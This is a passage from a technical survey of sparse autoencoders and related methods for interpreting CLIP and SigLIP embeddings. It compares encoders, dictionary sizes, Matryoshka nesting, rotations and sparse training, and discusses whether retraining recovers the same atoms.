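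With BatchTopK, an embedding's code depends on the other embeddings in the batch, which would be awkward after training, when a user may want the code of a single image. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest positive weight from each of several training batches and use that average as a fixed threshold for all atoms. This makes the trained BatchTopK SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold.

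### Settings and dead atoms

SAEs for dual-encoder embeddings are small compared with those in language-model research. Papadimitriou and colleagues used 4,096 atoms and trained on 600,000 embeddings of the images and captions in MSCOCO, all scaled to length 1. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a million embeddings from LAION, an expansion factor of 8 and a target of 20 active atoms. Rao and colleagues also used an expansion factor of 8, which gave 8,192 atoms for one CLIP model's 1,024-coordinate embeddings. For an embedding with 512 coordinates and 4,096 atoms, $W$ and $D$ have about 2.1 million entries each.

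With a million embeddings, 20 active atoms per embedding and 4,096 atoms, each atom is active about 4,900 times on average. Actual use is far less even, and some atoms, called dead atoms, may never become active. Training does not change an inactive atom, so an atom that starts out pointing away from all the data, or that always scores slightly lower than its neighbours, cannot recover. If 1,000 of the 4,096 atoms are dead, the dictionary effectively has 3,096.

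One remedy for dead atoms is resampling, which periodically gives them new starting values. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs usually rely on an extra loss term instead. Bussmann and colleagues describe the standard version, which trains the highest-scoring dead atoms, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the error $r$ left by the active atoms. The term has a small coefficient, usually 1/32, so it has little influence on the atoms already in use. It gives the dead atoms something to fit, but the error they fit need not correspond to a concept.

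Whether an atom counts as dead also depends on the sample. An atom for a rare animal may stay inactive on 10,000 photographs that don't show the animal, then respond correctly to the first one that does.

### The limits of a single pass

ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK all compute every score in one multiplication, before it is clear which atoms will be active. The three atoms from the earlier example, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), show why this matters. Take the input (0.8, 0.6), leave out the offsets, and let each encoder row equal its atom, so that the scores are dot products. They are 0.8 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.96 for c. TopK with $k=2$ keeps c and a, and the reconstruction is

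$$0.96\,(0.6,\,0.8)+0.8\,(1,\,0)=(1.376,\ 0.768)$$

This overshoots, with a squared error of 0.36, because atoms a and c overlap and the sum counts their common part twice. Using only c would have given an error of 0.08, and using all three atoms would have given 0.92. The error comes from the weights rather than the choice of a and c, since 0.35a + 0.75c gives exactly (0.8, 0.6).

Training can correct this in part, because the encoder rows don't have to equal the atoms. With the row (1, −0.75) for a and (0, 1.25) for c, the scores for this input are exactly 0.35 and 0.75. The negative entry subtracts c's contribution from a's score. These rows give the right weights for every input made up of a and c.

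But they fail for other combinations. The input (0.3, 0.9) is 0.5b + 0.5c, and the row (0, 1.25) gives c a score of 1.125 instead of 0.5. The row (1.67, 0) would give 0.5 here, but 1.33 for the first input, where 0.75 is correct. The right score for c depends on which other atom is active, so no single row works for every input. In two dimensions, an encoder could avoid the problem by never using c, since a and b can rebuild every point with positive coordinates. This would not work with 20 active atoms and 512 coordinates, because no fixed set of 20 atoms could rebuild every embedding.

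The lasso handles such cases because it adjusts each weight based on the others, over many iterations. A trained encoder replaces these iterations with one fixed calculation, which is much faster but only approximates the best sparse code for the dictionary.

### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, put some of the search back. Their encoder uses matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang introduced for signal processing in 1993. It starts with the centred embedding as the residual, the part still to explain, and then repeats these steps:

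1. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the residual.
2. Use that dot product as the atom's weight.
3. Subtract the weighted atom from the residual.

The method computes scores with the dictionary, so it has no separate matrix $W$. For the input (0.8, 0.6), the first step picks c with a weight of 0.96 and leaves the residual (0.224, −0.168). The residual's dot product with a is only 0.224, because c already accounts for most of the input's component along a. The second step picks a with that weight. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0.768), with a squared error of 0.028, compared with 0.36 for TopK with the same two atoms.

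Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the weight it assigns, so adding atoms never makes the reconstruction worse. When Costa and colleagues raised the number of active atoms in trained SAEs, the matching pursuit SAE's error kept falling, whereas the error of TopK SAEs could rise, as in the example.

Matching pursuit still does not find the best code. The correct weights for c and a are 0.75 and 0.35, but it assigned 0.96 and 0.224 and did not revise the first weight after choosing the second atom. A related algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, recalculates all the weights after each choice and would have found the exact solution. In the version that Dhimoïla and colleagues use, the dot product can also be negative. A third step in the example would give b a weight of −0.168, which removes the error but means a negative amount of snow if b stands for "snow". The method is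 also slower because it repeats the comparison with all the atoms each time it chooses one, so twenty active atoms take twenty rounds.

Costa and colleagues designed the method for concepts in a hierarchy. Dog breeds, for example, might share a strong "dog" direction and differ in weaker directions perpendicular to it. Once an encoder has subtracted the "dog" atom, the differences between breeds dominate the residual. To test the method, they generated data from 20 known directions, made up of 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs turned the child atoms towards their parents, merging the levels of the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept the levels apart but introduced false opposition between siblings. The matching pursuit SAE recovered the relationships both between levels and between siblings,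 as long as the siblings were not too similar.

This test favours matching pursuit because the test data have the structure that the method assumes. Costa and colleagues say they did not intend matching pursuit as a superior design in general, and that it may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports advantages for matching pursuit, but in small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

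Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on four vision models, including CLIP and SigLIP, and found that for the same number of active atoms, matching pursuit explained more variance than the alternatives. But for vision transformers, they did not train on the final embedding alone.

### Final embeddings, patch tokens and inner layers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector, called a patch token, for each one. CLIP's transformer models add a token for the whole image. The final layer's output for that token, projected into the shared space, is the image embedding. Costa and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on all the final layer's tokens, about 261 per image for the image-only model DINOv2.

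An atom learned from patch tokens can respond to one part of a picture and so indicate where something is, while an atom learned from embeddings can only describe the image as a whole. Patch tokens generally lie outside the shared space where cosine similarity with a text embedding is meaningful, so researchers cannot name their atoms directly by comparing them with word embeddings. With an SAE on an inner layer, researchers can change an atom's weight and observe how the output changes, because the model processes that layer's vectors further. The final embedding is only compared with other embeddings.

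Most comparisons of sparsifying functions come from the inner layers of language models. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK with the same number of active atoms. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than TopK on the smaller models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also reconstructed better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma 2 2B it preserved the model's next-word predictions better only with 16 active atoms, not with 32 or 64.

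These rankings may not hold for embeddings. In Bussmann and colleagues' test, BatchTopK used a single atom for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Those with very few atoms were mainly the markers that open a text, which carry little information. An image embedding always summarises a whole picture, so there may be less to gain from letting the number of atoms vary.

### Reconstruction compared

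Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five methods on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, a model that generates sequences instead of matching pairs. Four of the methods were SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. The fifth was semi-NMF, which has no encoder and instead factors the whole collection of embeddings into a matrix of atoms and a matrix of non-negative weights. For each method they plotted the number of active atoms against $R^2$, the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

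$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding. Always predicting the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. At equal sparsity, all four SAEs explained more variance than semi-NMF. TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK gave the best results on all four models, with BatchTopK slightly ahead. TopK and BatchTopK were also more stable to train and needed less tuning, so Papadimitriou and colleagues used BatchTopK for the rest of their work.

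Dhimoïla and colleagues left out semi-NMF but added matching pursuit. Their results for CLIP, with an expansion factor of 8 and a target of 20 active atoms, also include the dictionary's coherence (last column), normally defined as the largest cosine similarity between any two atoms.

| Encoder | Active atoms | $R^2$ | Sum of weights | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 19.8 | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
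| JumpReLU | 17.4 | 0.74 | 2.48 | 0.50 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.78 | 2.59 | 0.51 |
| BatchTopK | 20 on average | 0.78 | 2.65 | 0.55 |
| Matching pursuit | 20 | 0.86 | 2.94 | 0.99 |

The ReLU SAE's weights add up to less than half the total that the other encoders assign to a similar number of atoms, which is consistent with shrinkage. JumpReLU may score lower than TopK partly because it uses fewer atoms. TopK and BatchTopK score about the same, so letting the number of active atoms vary has little or no advantage here. Matching pursuit scores much higher than the others. In a further comparison with about 50 active atoms, it reached 0.93, against 0.84 for TopK and BatchTopK, 0.81 for JumpReLU and 0.72 for ReLU.

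Matching pursuit's lead on final embeddings suggests that a single pass loses a substantial part of what a dictionary of this size could explain. But its dictionary has a coherence of 0.99, so at least two of its atoms are almost identical. Dhimoïla and colleagues warn that the method may learn duplicates, because once it has subtracted one atom, a near-copy can fit some of the remaining noise without penalty. In a one-pass encoder, two similar atoms tend to get high scores together and make the reconstruction overshoot, which should push training towards more distinct atoms. That fits the coherence of about 0.5 for JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, but not the 0.99 for ReLU. Costa and colleagues also found that matching pursuit's atoms overlapped more overall than those of other SAEs, but that atoms active at the same time overlapped less.

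### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

A high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the atoms correspond to concepts. When the data include both images and texts, the modality gap counts as variance, so a model can explain part of the variance just by separating images from texts. Predicting the mean image embedding for every image and the mean text embedding for every text would give an $R^2$ of about 0.25, based on the gap size and average similarities that Liang and colleagues measured for CLIP.

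Sparsity can also favour atoms that combine concepts. Suppose that "dog" and "snow" have perpendicular atoms, and that both atoms have a weight of 1 in many photographs, for a total weight of 2. If the dictionary has a spare atom halfway between them, that atom alone can rebuild the same embedding with a weight of 1.41. Using it lowers the L1 penalty and, in a TopK SAE, frees a place for another atom. However, it also leaves the "snow" atom inactive for photographs that contain snow.

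Rao and colleagues often found atoms that people can interpret, but they acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee this. Many dictionaries can fit the same embeddings, so some methods narrow the choice with extra conditions. Archetypal SAEs build every atom from averages of real embeddings, and other methods add a loss on image-text pairs.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the problem on artificial embeddings built from known atoms, some of them shared by images and texts, with similarity statistics that imitated CLIP's. A matching pursuit SAE reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. They then paired each learned atom with a true one as well as possible and checked whether the two were active on the same inputs. The average matching accuracy was only 0.29. Adding a loss on image-text pairs raised it to 0.52, and $R^2$ was again at least 0.99, so $R^2$ was almost no help in telling which dictionary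 was closer to the true one.

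## How many atoms to use

Researchers fix the number of atoms before training. Most of the CLIP dictionaries described so far have 8 times as many atoms as the embedding has coordinates, but one group has used up to 32 times as many, and another argues that extra atoms are unnecessary. The choice affects accuracy, and it can also change how the same photograph is described, because larger dictionaries tend to have more specific atoms in place of general ones.

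### Splitting and absorption

Suppose that each dog's embedding is the sum of a "dog" direction of length 1 and a perpendicular direction of length 0.5 for its breed. A small dictionary may have room for only one dog atom, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 for each dog. A larger dictionary could keep this atom and add one for each breed, so that a retriever has two active atoms with a total weight of 1.5. It could also replace the "dog" atom with breed atoms that each point along the sum of the two directions, which researchers call splitting. A retriever then needs only one atom, with a weight of 1.12, and the reconstruction is still exact. Training favours splitting because it uses fewer active atoms and less total weight.

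*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the term for cases like this one, where no general atom remains. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues use it for any atom that becomes two or more in a larger dictionary, and do not consider it a problem in itself. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found one atom for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Combining the two atoms covers both kinds of token.

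Absorption is harder to notice. The general atom stays in the dictionary but stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover. Take "animal", "dog" and "retriever" as three perpendicular directions of length 1, so that a retriever's embedding is the sum of all three. Both codes in this table rebuild the embeddings exactly:

| Photograph | One atom per concept | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
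| Retriever | animal 1, dog 1, retriever 1 | retriever 1.73 |
| Other dog | animal 1, dog 1 | dog 1.41 |
| Other animal | animal 1 | animal 1 |

After absorption, the "retriever" atom points along the sum of all three directions, and the "dog" atom along the sum of "animal" and "dog". Each photograph needs only one active atom, and the total weight for a retriever falls from 3 to 1.73. A one-pass encoder can compute this code. For example, its row for the "animal" atom can be the "animal" direction minus the "dog" direction, which gives a score of 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Someone who looked through the photographs that activate the "animal" atom would see only animals and have no reason to suspect that it misses every dog.

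An SAE can learn the wrong atoms even when it has the right number of them. Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions, using an SAE with exactly four atoms and an L1 penalty. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that one direction appeared only together with another, as "dog" does with "animal", the SAE showed absorption. The general atom stopped responding when both directions were present, and the specific atom turned to point along their sum. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

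The same thing happened in real language models. One atom in a Gemma SAE responded to words starting with "s" but not to "short", which had its own atom. The "short" atom was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general atom, but its weight was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from the "short" atom, the atom no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the number of atoms or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

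All these SAEs were trained on the inner layers of language models. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, mention absorption as one possible reason their CLIP atoms are not exactly perpendicular, but they did not measure it. The calculation in the table applies to any embedding that adds a specific direction to a general one, so absorption is likely in CLIP dictionaries too. If it occurs, an inactive "dog" atom would not rule out a dog.

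### Why no dictionary size is correct

Splitting has no natural end. An atom for retrievers can split into atoms for golden and Labrador retrievers, and each of those into atoms for puppies and adults, or for dogs indoors and outdoors. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for each training image, pointing along that image's centred embedding. It would reconstruct every training embedding exactly with a single active atom, but its atoms would represent individual photographs rather than concepts. Until that extreme is reached, adding atoms can always improve reconstruction or sparsity without hurting the other, so these two measures can't show when a dictionary is large enough.

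The useful level of detail depends on the task. An "animal" atom may be enough to separate pets from furniture, while a dog breeder would need atoms for breeds. The number of atoms in a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of how many concepts CLIP represents.

Zaigrajew and colleagues did not find more nameable atoms in larger dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, 238 atoms passed all their naming tests with a dictionary of 6,144 atoms, 232 with 12,288, and 238 with 24,576. But their tests compare atoms with a fixed list of single words, so an atom for "golden retriever puppy indoors" would probably fail even if its meaning were clear.

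### Matryoshka SAEs

If no single level of detail is right, an SAE could learn several at once. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to do this by rebuilding each input several times during training, using more atoms each time. Researchers differ in what they nest.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests dictionaries. A small group of atoms must rebuild the input on its own, and so must each larger group containing it, up to the full dictionary. This counters absorption. If the smallest group contains "animal" but not "dog", the "animal" atom has to respond to dogs because no other atom in the group can represent them. In artificial data with general and specific directions, a standard SAE showed absorption and the nested one did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested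 dictionaries also substantially reduce splitting and absorption on Gemma 2 2B but do not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues, who applied the idea to CLIP, nest codes instead. Their encoder computes the scores once, then keeps the $k$ highest for several values of $k$, from 64 up to the full 6,144. This gives $h$ codes $z_1,\dots,z_h$, each containing all the active atoms of the one before. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

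$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\|x-\hat{x}_i\|^2,\qquad \hat{x}_i=Dz_i+b$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ sets the weight of each code. In one version all the coefficients are equal. In the other they fall from 7 for the smallest $k$ to 1 for the largest, which favours sparser codes. An ordinary TopK SAE has only one of these terms.

Suppose an embedding has atom scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and $k$ takes the values 1, 2 and 4. The first reconstruction uses only the atom scored 0.9, the second adds the atom scored 0.5, and the third uses all four. The strongest atom affects all three reconstruction errors, while the two weakest affect only the last. Training therefore pushes the strong atoms to give a good rough reconstruction and the weak ones to refine it. After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the limit and keep every atom with a positive score.

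Zaigrajew and colleagues expect small values of $k$ to capture broad concepts and larger values to add detail. But $k$ only limits how many atoms a code contains, so even a small code can use any atom in the dictionary. If a retriever's code could contain only one atom from the table above, the best choice would be the "retriever" atom that has absorbed "dog" and "animal". Nesting codes therefore doesn't protect against absorption the way nesting dictionaries does. To support their claim of a hierarchy, they show that reconstruction keeps improving as they add atoms from strongest to weakest, but this doesn't test whether the strongest atoms are also the most general.

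### Reading a code of a thousand atoms

Zaigrajew and colleagues summarise their results on CLIP as a cosine similarity of 0.99, less than 10% of the variance unexplained, and about 80% sparsity, meaning that about 80% of the weights are zero. With 6,144 atoms, that leaves about 1,230 active for each image, more than the embedding's 768 coordinates.

The table gives their results on ImageNet photographs. The number of active atoms was calculated from the share of zeros. The Matryoshka rows use the version that favours sparser codes.

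| SAE | Atoms | Zeros | Active atoms | Cosine similarity | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=64$ | 6,144 | 95.0% | 307 | 0.912 | 17.2% |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 6,144 | 90.0% | 614 | 0.994 | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka | 6,144 | 82.9% | 1,051 | 0.997 | 0.7% |
| Matryoshka | 12,288 | 88.4% | 1,425 | 0.998 | 0.5% |
| Matryoshka | 24,576 | 92.7% | 1,794 | 0.999 | 0.3% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues report that larger Matryoshka dictionaries improve both sparsity and reconstruction. The share of zeros rises only because the dictionary grows faster than the number of active atoms. That number also rises, so the larger dictionaries are worse for a person reading the code.

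In the TopK rows, a limit of 64 should leave 99% of the weights at zero, not the reported 95%, so the researchers may have tested these SAEs with more active atoms than they had in training. Even so, the TopK SAE with $k=256$ comes close to the Matryoshka SAE on photographs while using far fewer active atoms. The Matryoshka SAE has a clearer advantage on captions, which neither SAE was trained on. Its cosine similarity there was 0.971, compared with 0.742 for TopK.

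A similarity of 0.997 is also less impressive with 1,051 active atoms than it would be with 20. The embeddings have 768 coordinates, so any 768 linearly independent atoms can rebuild every embedding exactly if their weights may be negative. An SAE's weights can't be negative, which makes the task harder, but an SAE that uses more atoms than the embedding has coordinates doesn't have to be selective about which ones it uses.

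Reading 1,051 names for a single photograph would take over 17 minutes at one per second. In practice people look at the strongest few, and Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute small weights to reconstruction rather than meaning. But the high similarity is for the full code, not the part people read. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) measured what a short code preserves by training a Matryoshka SAE of the same size on ImageNet and removing its weaker weights. With about 8 active atoms per image, the cosine similarity was 0.87 and 25% of the variance remained unexplained.

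### Rotating the axes instead

Kubaty and colleagues question whether extra atoms are needed. They argue that embeddings are hard to read mainly because their coordinates point in unhelpful directions, which a new set of axes could fix. Their method, CEDAR, subtracts the average embedding, rotates the result, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values, and rotates back. They train the rotation to minimize the reconstruction error. A rotation preserves lengths, so it can reduce the error only by concentrating each embedding in fewer coordinates. During training, $k$ falls gradually from 768 to 10, then varies randomly between 1 and 19.

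Each new axis acts as an atom, so CEDAR has 768 perpendicular atoms and an expansion factor of 1. Kubaty and colleagues emphasise that the transformation is invertible, so it loses nothing when all the coordinates are kept. This is true of every rotation, including useless ones, so the methods should be compared on codes that use few atoms. The table shows how many active atoms each method needed on ImageNet to leave a given share of the variance unexplained. The four SAEs each have 6,144 atoms.

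| Method | 35% unexplained | 30% unexplained | 25% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| TopK SAE | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| CEDAR | 2.7 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| ReLU SAE | 6.8 | 13.7 | 27.3 |

CEDAR needs about as many atoms as most of the SAEs for a rough reconstruction, but more than they do as the reconstruction becomes more accurate. It needs 1.7 times as many atoms as BatchTopK with 35% of the variance unexplained and 2.7 times as many with 25%. The setup also favoured CEDAR, because Kubaty and colleagues trained it for codes of about 10 atoms, but trained the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 64 and 32 active atoms, respectively, and then removed the weaker ones.

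Counting active atoms is biased in the other direction, because picking one atom out of 6,144 conveys more information than picking one out of 768. Kubaty and colleagues therefore also compare the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the active atoms. With 30% of the variance unexplained, this logarithm was 30 for CEDAR, 21 for BatchTopK and 35 for TopK. However, it ignores the signs of the weights, and CEDAR's weights can be negative, which adds information to the code but makes it harder to read.

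In two small studies, with 23 and 22 participants and eight images each, people preferred CEDAR's words to those of the Matryoshka SAE and more often judged them relevant. The studies did not include BatchTopK, which had the shortest codes.

BatchTopK's shorter codes show only that a larger dictionary compresses embeddings better. They do not prove that CLIP represents more than 768 concepts, because splitting and absorption would shorten the codes of a larger dictionary even if a few hundred concepts accounted for everything.

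*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* also uses perpendicular atoms. It first applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a collection of embeddings varies most, and keeps a chosen number of them. It then rotates these directions with Varimax, a method from 1958, so that each image has a few large weights and many near zero. Varimax favours rotations that make the sum of the weights' fourth powers large. For example, two weights of 0.71 have fourth powers that sum to about 0.5, and rotating them into 1 and 0 raises the sum to 1.

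Choosing a number of atoms only makes sense if the embeddings favour some directions over others. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* tests this by comparing the embeddings with copies in which each one is rotated separately at random, which removes any preferred directions. ImageNet embeddings differed clearly from their rotated copies, while embeddings of random noise did not, so CLIP's embeddings of photographs have preferred directions.

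The paper also proves that Varimax recovers the true directions if the weights of different concepts are statistically independent and take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would. Weights that are usually zero can easily meet the second condition. Hierarchies violate the first. For example, every retriever is a dog, so the weights for "retriever" and "dog" are not independent.

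The method rebuilt embeddings more accurately than SpLiCE did with a similar number of concepts. Fifty atoms were enough to be useful on Waterbirds, a collection of images in which the background often misleads CLIP about the type of bird. Removing the atoms that tracked the background raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 38% to 61%. The experiments didn't compare the method with SAEs, so they don't show whether a larger learned dictionary would have done better.

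One advantage of perpendicular atoms for reading is that a dictionary of them could not contain both the "animal" atom and the "dog" atom that absorbed "animal" in the earlier example, since those two have a cosine of 0.71. But a perpendicular dictionary can have at most 768 atoms, fewer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Similar concepts also can't each have an atom that points directly at them. If the embeddings of retrievers and terriers overlap, the dictionary has to describe at least one of them as a combination of atoms.

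### Training CLIP to be sparse

SAEs and rotations both work on an already trained model. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, instead trained a new model whose embeddings are sparse. They added a ReLU after CLIP's final projection to set negative coordinates to zero, and increased the projection's outputs 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296. The model still learns by matching images to captions, with no decoder or reconstruction loss.

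In small-scale tests, both ReLU and the extra coordinates were necessary. ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and extra coordinates alone neither improved accuracy nor produced any zeros. This may be because two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no coordinate is nonzero in both. Unrelated images then need separate sets of coordinates, and 768 would soon run out. Expansion therefore matters more for non-negative codes than for CEDAR, which allows negative weights.

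Qin and colleagues also adjusted the sparsity through the temperature $\tau$. In the original CLIP, $1/\tau$ reached 100. Capping it at 50 gave about 470 active coordinates per ImageNet photograph, and capping it at 40 gave about 340. In the small-scale tests, a cap of 20 reduced accuracy substantially. The researchers cannot fully explain the effect.

Qin and colleagues trained the full-size models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs and compared them with an ordinary CLIP model of the same type. With a cap of 50, the sparse model averaged 75.6% on six zero-shot classification tests, against 75.1% for ordinary CLIP, but it scored lower on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%). It was also worse at retrieval: given a caption, it ranked the right photograph first 43.7% of the time, against 45.5% for ordinary CLIP. The model with a lower cap did so 41.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that sparse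 training makes the embedding emphasize the main subject, while captions often mention several things.

To assess interpretability, they used OpenAI's CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate the same coordinate are. The sparser model scored 0.56 on ImageNet, compared with 0.52 for two published SAEs for CLIP and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. The encoders differ, so the training method alone may not explain the small gap. A few hundred active coordinates are still too many to read in full. Some coordinates also changed meaning during training, including one that went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham".

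The larger projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the accuracy comes from the sparsity or from these extra parameters. A more basic limitation is that they had to train a new model, and they acknowledge that findings about it do not transfer directly to existing CLIP models. A company that wants to understand its current image search would have to replace the encoder and recompute every stored embedding, and the findings would then apply to the new system.

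## Whether retraining finds the same atoms

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If two seeds produce different atoms from the same embeddings, an atom may be an accident of one run rather than a property of CLIP. Someone who audits an image collection with one dictionary could then reach different conclusions with another, even if both reconstruct the embeddings well.

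Whether two training runs should find the same atoms depends first on whether the embeddings determine a single dictionary. Several theorems cover the case where the data really are sparse sums of atoms.

### When sparse data determine their dictionary

No method can recover the order of the atoms or their lengths, because the weights can compensate for a change in either. A dictionary therefore counts as unique if all others that represent the data equally sparsely differ from it only in the order and lengths of their atoms.

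Sparsity helps because it confines the data to lower-dimensional subspaces. Suppose there are four atoms in three dimensions and each data point combines exactly two of them in varying amounts. Each pair of atoms spans a plane, so the points lie on six planes through the origin. With enough points on every plane, the planes can be identified from the data, and each atom lies along a line where three of them meet. If each point combined three atoms, the points would spread through the space instead of lying on these planes.

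*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves uniqueness for dictionaries with as many atoms as coordinates. If there are $d$ of each, the codes are random and sparse, and there is no noise, a number of data points proportional to $d\log d$ is enough to determine the dictionary. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the dictionary efficiently, given more data and codes with at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ nonzero weights. The theorem does not cover overcomplete dictionaries.

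Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, do cover them. Their result requires that no two codes with at most $k$ nonzero weights produce the same vector (the spark condition). The earlier example with "dog", "snow" and "sled" violates this for $k=2$, since one point was both 0.6 "dog" plus 0.8 "snow" and 1 "sled". If the condition holds and the data include $k+1$ random points for every combination of $k$ atoms, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds each data point from $k$ atoms must be the original. With 4,096 atoms and $k=20$, that requires about $10^{55}$ embeddings.

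This number is sufficient but not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer combinations are needed, although its theorem still requires an astronomical number of points. The paper also allows for noise, which produces a proportional error in the atoms, and for dictionaries with too many atoms. Each surplus atom reduces by at least one the number of true atoms that the theorem guarantees. This matters because nobody knows how many atoms an SAE for CLIP should have.

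Guarantees with realistic amounts of data need stronger conditions. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave an algorithm that provably recovers an overcomplete dictionary in a reasonable time if:

- the atoms are incoherent, meaning that no two have a cosine above $\mu/\sqrt{d}$ for some small $\mu$
- each data point uses at most about $\sqrt{d}/(\mu\log d)$ atoms, times a small constant
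- the nonzero weights average zero and are not too close to zero
- atoms do not occur together much more often than they would by chance

### Where embeddings fall short

Embeddings probably fail all four conditions. For 512 coordinates and $\mu=1$, the limit is 3.6 active atoms, before a small constant lowers it further, while the SAEs that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained on CLIP use about 20. Their least coherent dictionaries had a coherence of about 0.5, which corresponds to a $\mu$ of 11 and a limit below one atom. The true dictionary, if there is one, may be less coherent than the learned ones. *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) later allowed much denser codes, up to $d$ divided by a power of $\log d$, but only for dictionaries that meet a further condition.

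SAE weights are never negative, so the nonzero ones can't average zero. Concepts also occur together far more often than they would by chance. If 1 photograph in 50 shows a dog and 1 in 1,000 shows a retriever, the two concepts coincide 50 times as often as they would if independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

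These theorems give no reason to expect two runs to agree, although an embedding's dictionary may still be unique.

The theorems also assume that the data are linear in the weights. Dhimoïla and colleagues model an earlier step, in which some nonlinear process turns a set of concepts into an image or a text. CLIP and the SAE together are meant to invert that process, but the inversion has no unique solution without further assumptions.

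A standard example from probability shows why. Suppose that the amounts of two concepts vary independently and each follows a standard normal distribution. Plot them as points in a plane, then rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The new coordinates are also independent and normally distributed, but each one mixes both concepts. If the process that produced the data may be nonlinear, the data alone give no reason to prefer the original coordinates to the new ones. Stretching the axes first extends the argument to other continuous distributions. A linear model rules out rotations that vary with distance, and extra information, such as which images and texts belong together, can also narrow the choice. A dictionary could therefore be unique for a set of embeddings, and recur in every run, without its atoms being the concepts behind the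 images.

Even if one dictionary is best, training may not find it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the atoms of two runs converge if both runs minimize the same objective, the data are representative, training reaches the optimum, and every optimum has the same atoms. When two runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

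### Measuring stability on SigLIP2

To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair each atom of one with an atom of the other and average the cosines of the pairs:

$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the unit-length atoms of the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings between them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. Pairing the closest atoms first can miss it. Suppose atom 1 has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two atoms of the other dictionary, and atom 2 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing the closest atoms first gives cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5, while the other pairing averages 0.8.

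Two identical dictionaries score 1, but unrelated ones score above 0 because each atom has thousands of possible matches. Two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. The average also does not show how the cosines vary. A stability of 0.5 could mean that half of the atoms recur exactly and the rest are new, or that every atom has shifted by 60°.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings of images and captions, changing only the seed. The average stability over all pairs of runs was 0.16, hardly higher than for random directions. When they compared only the 512 atoms with the highest energy in each run, defined here as mean activation over all inputs, stability rose to 0.92.

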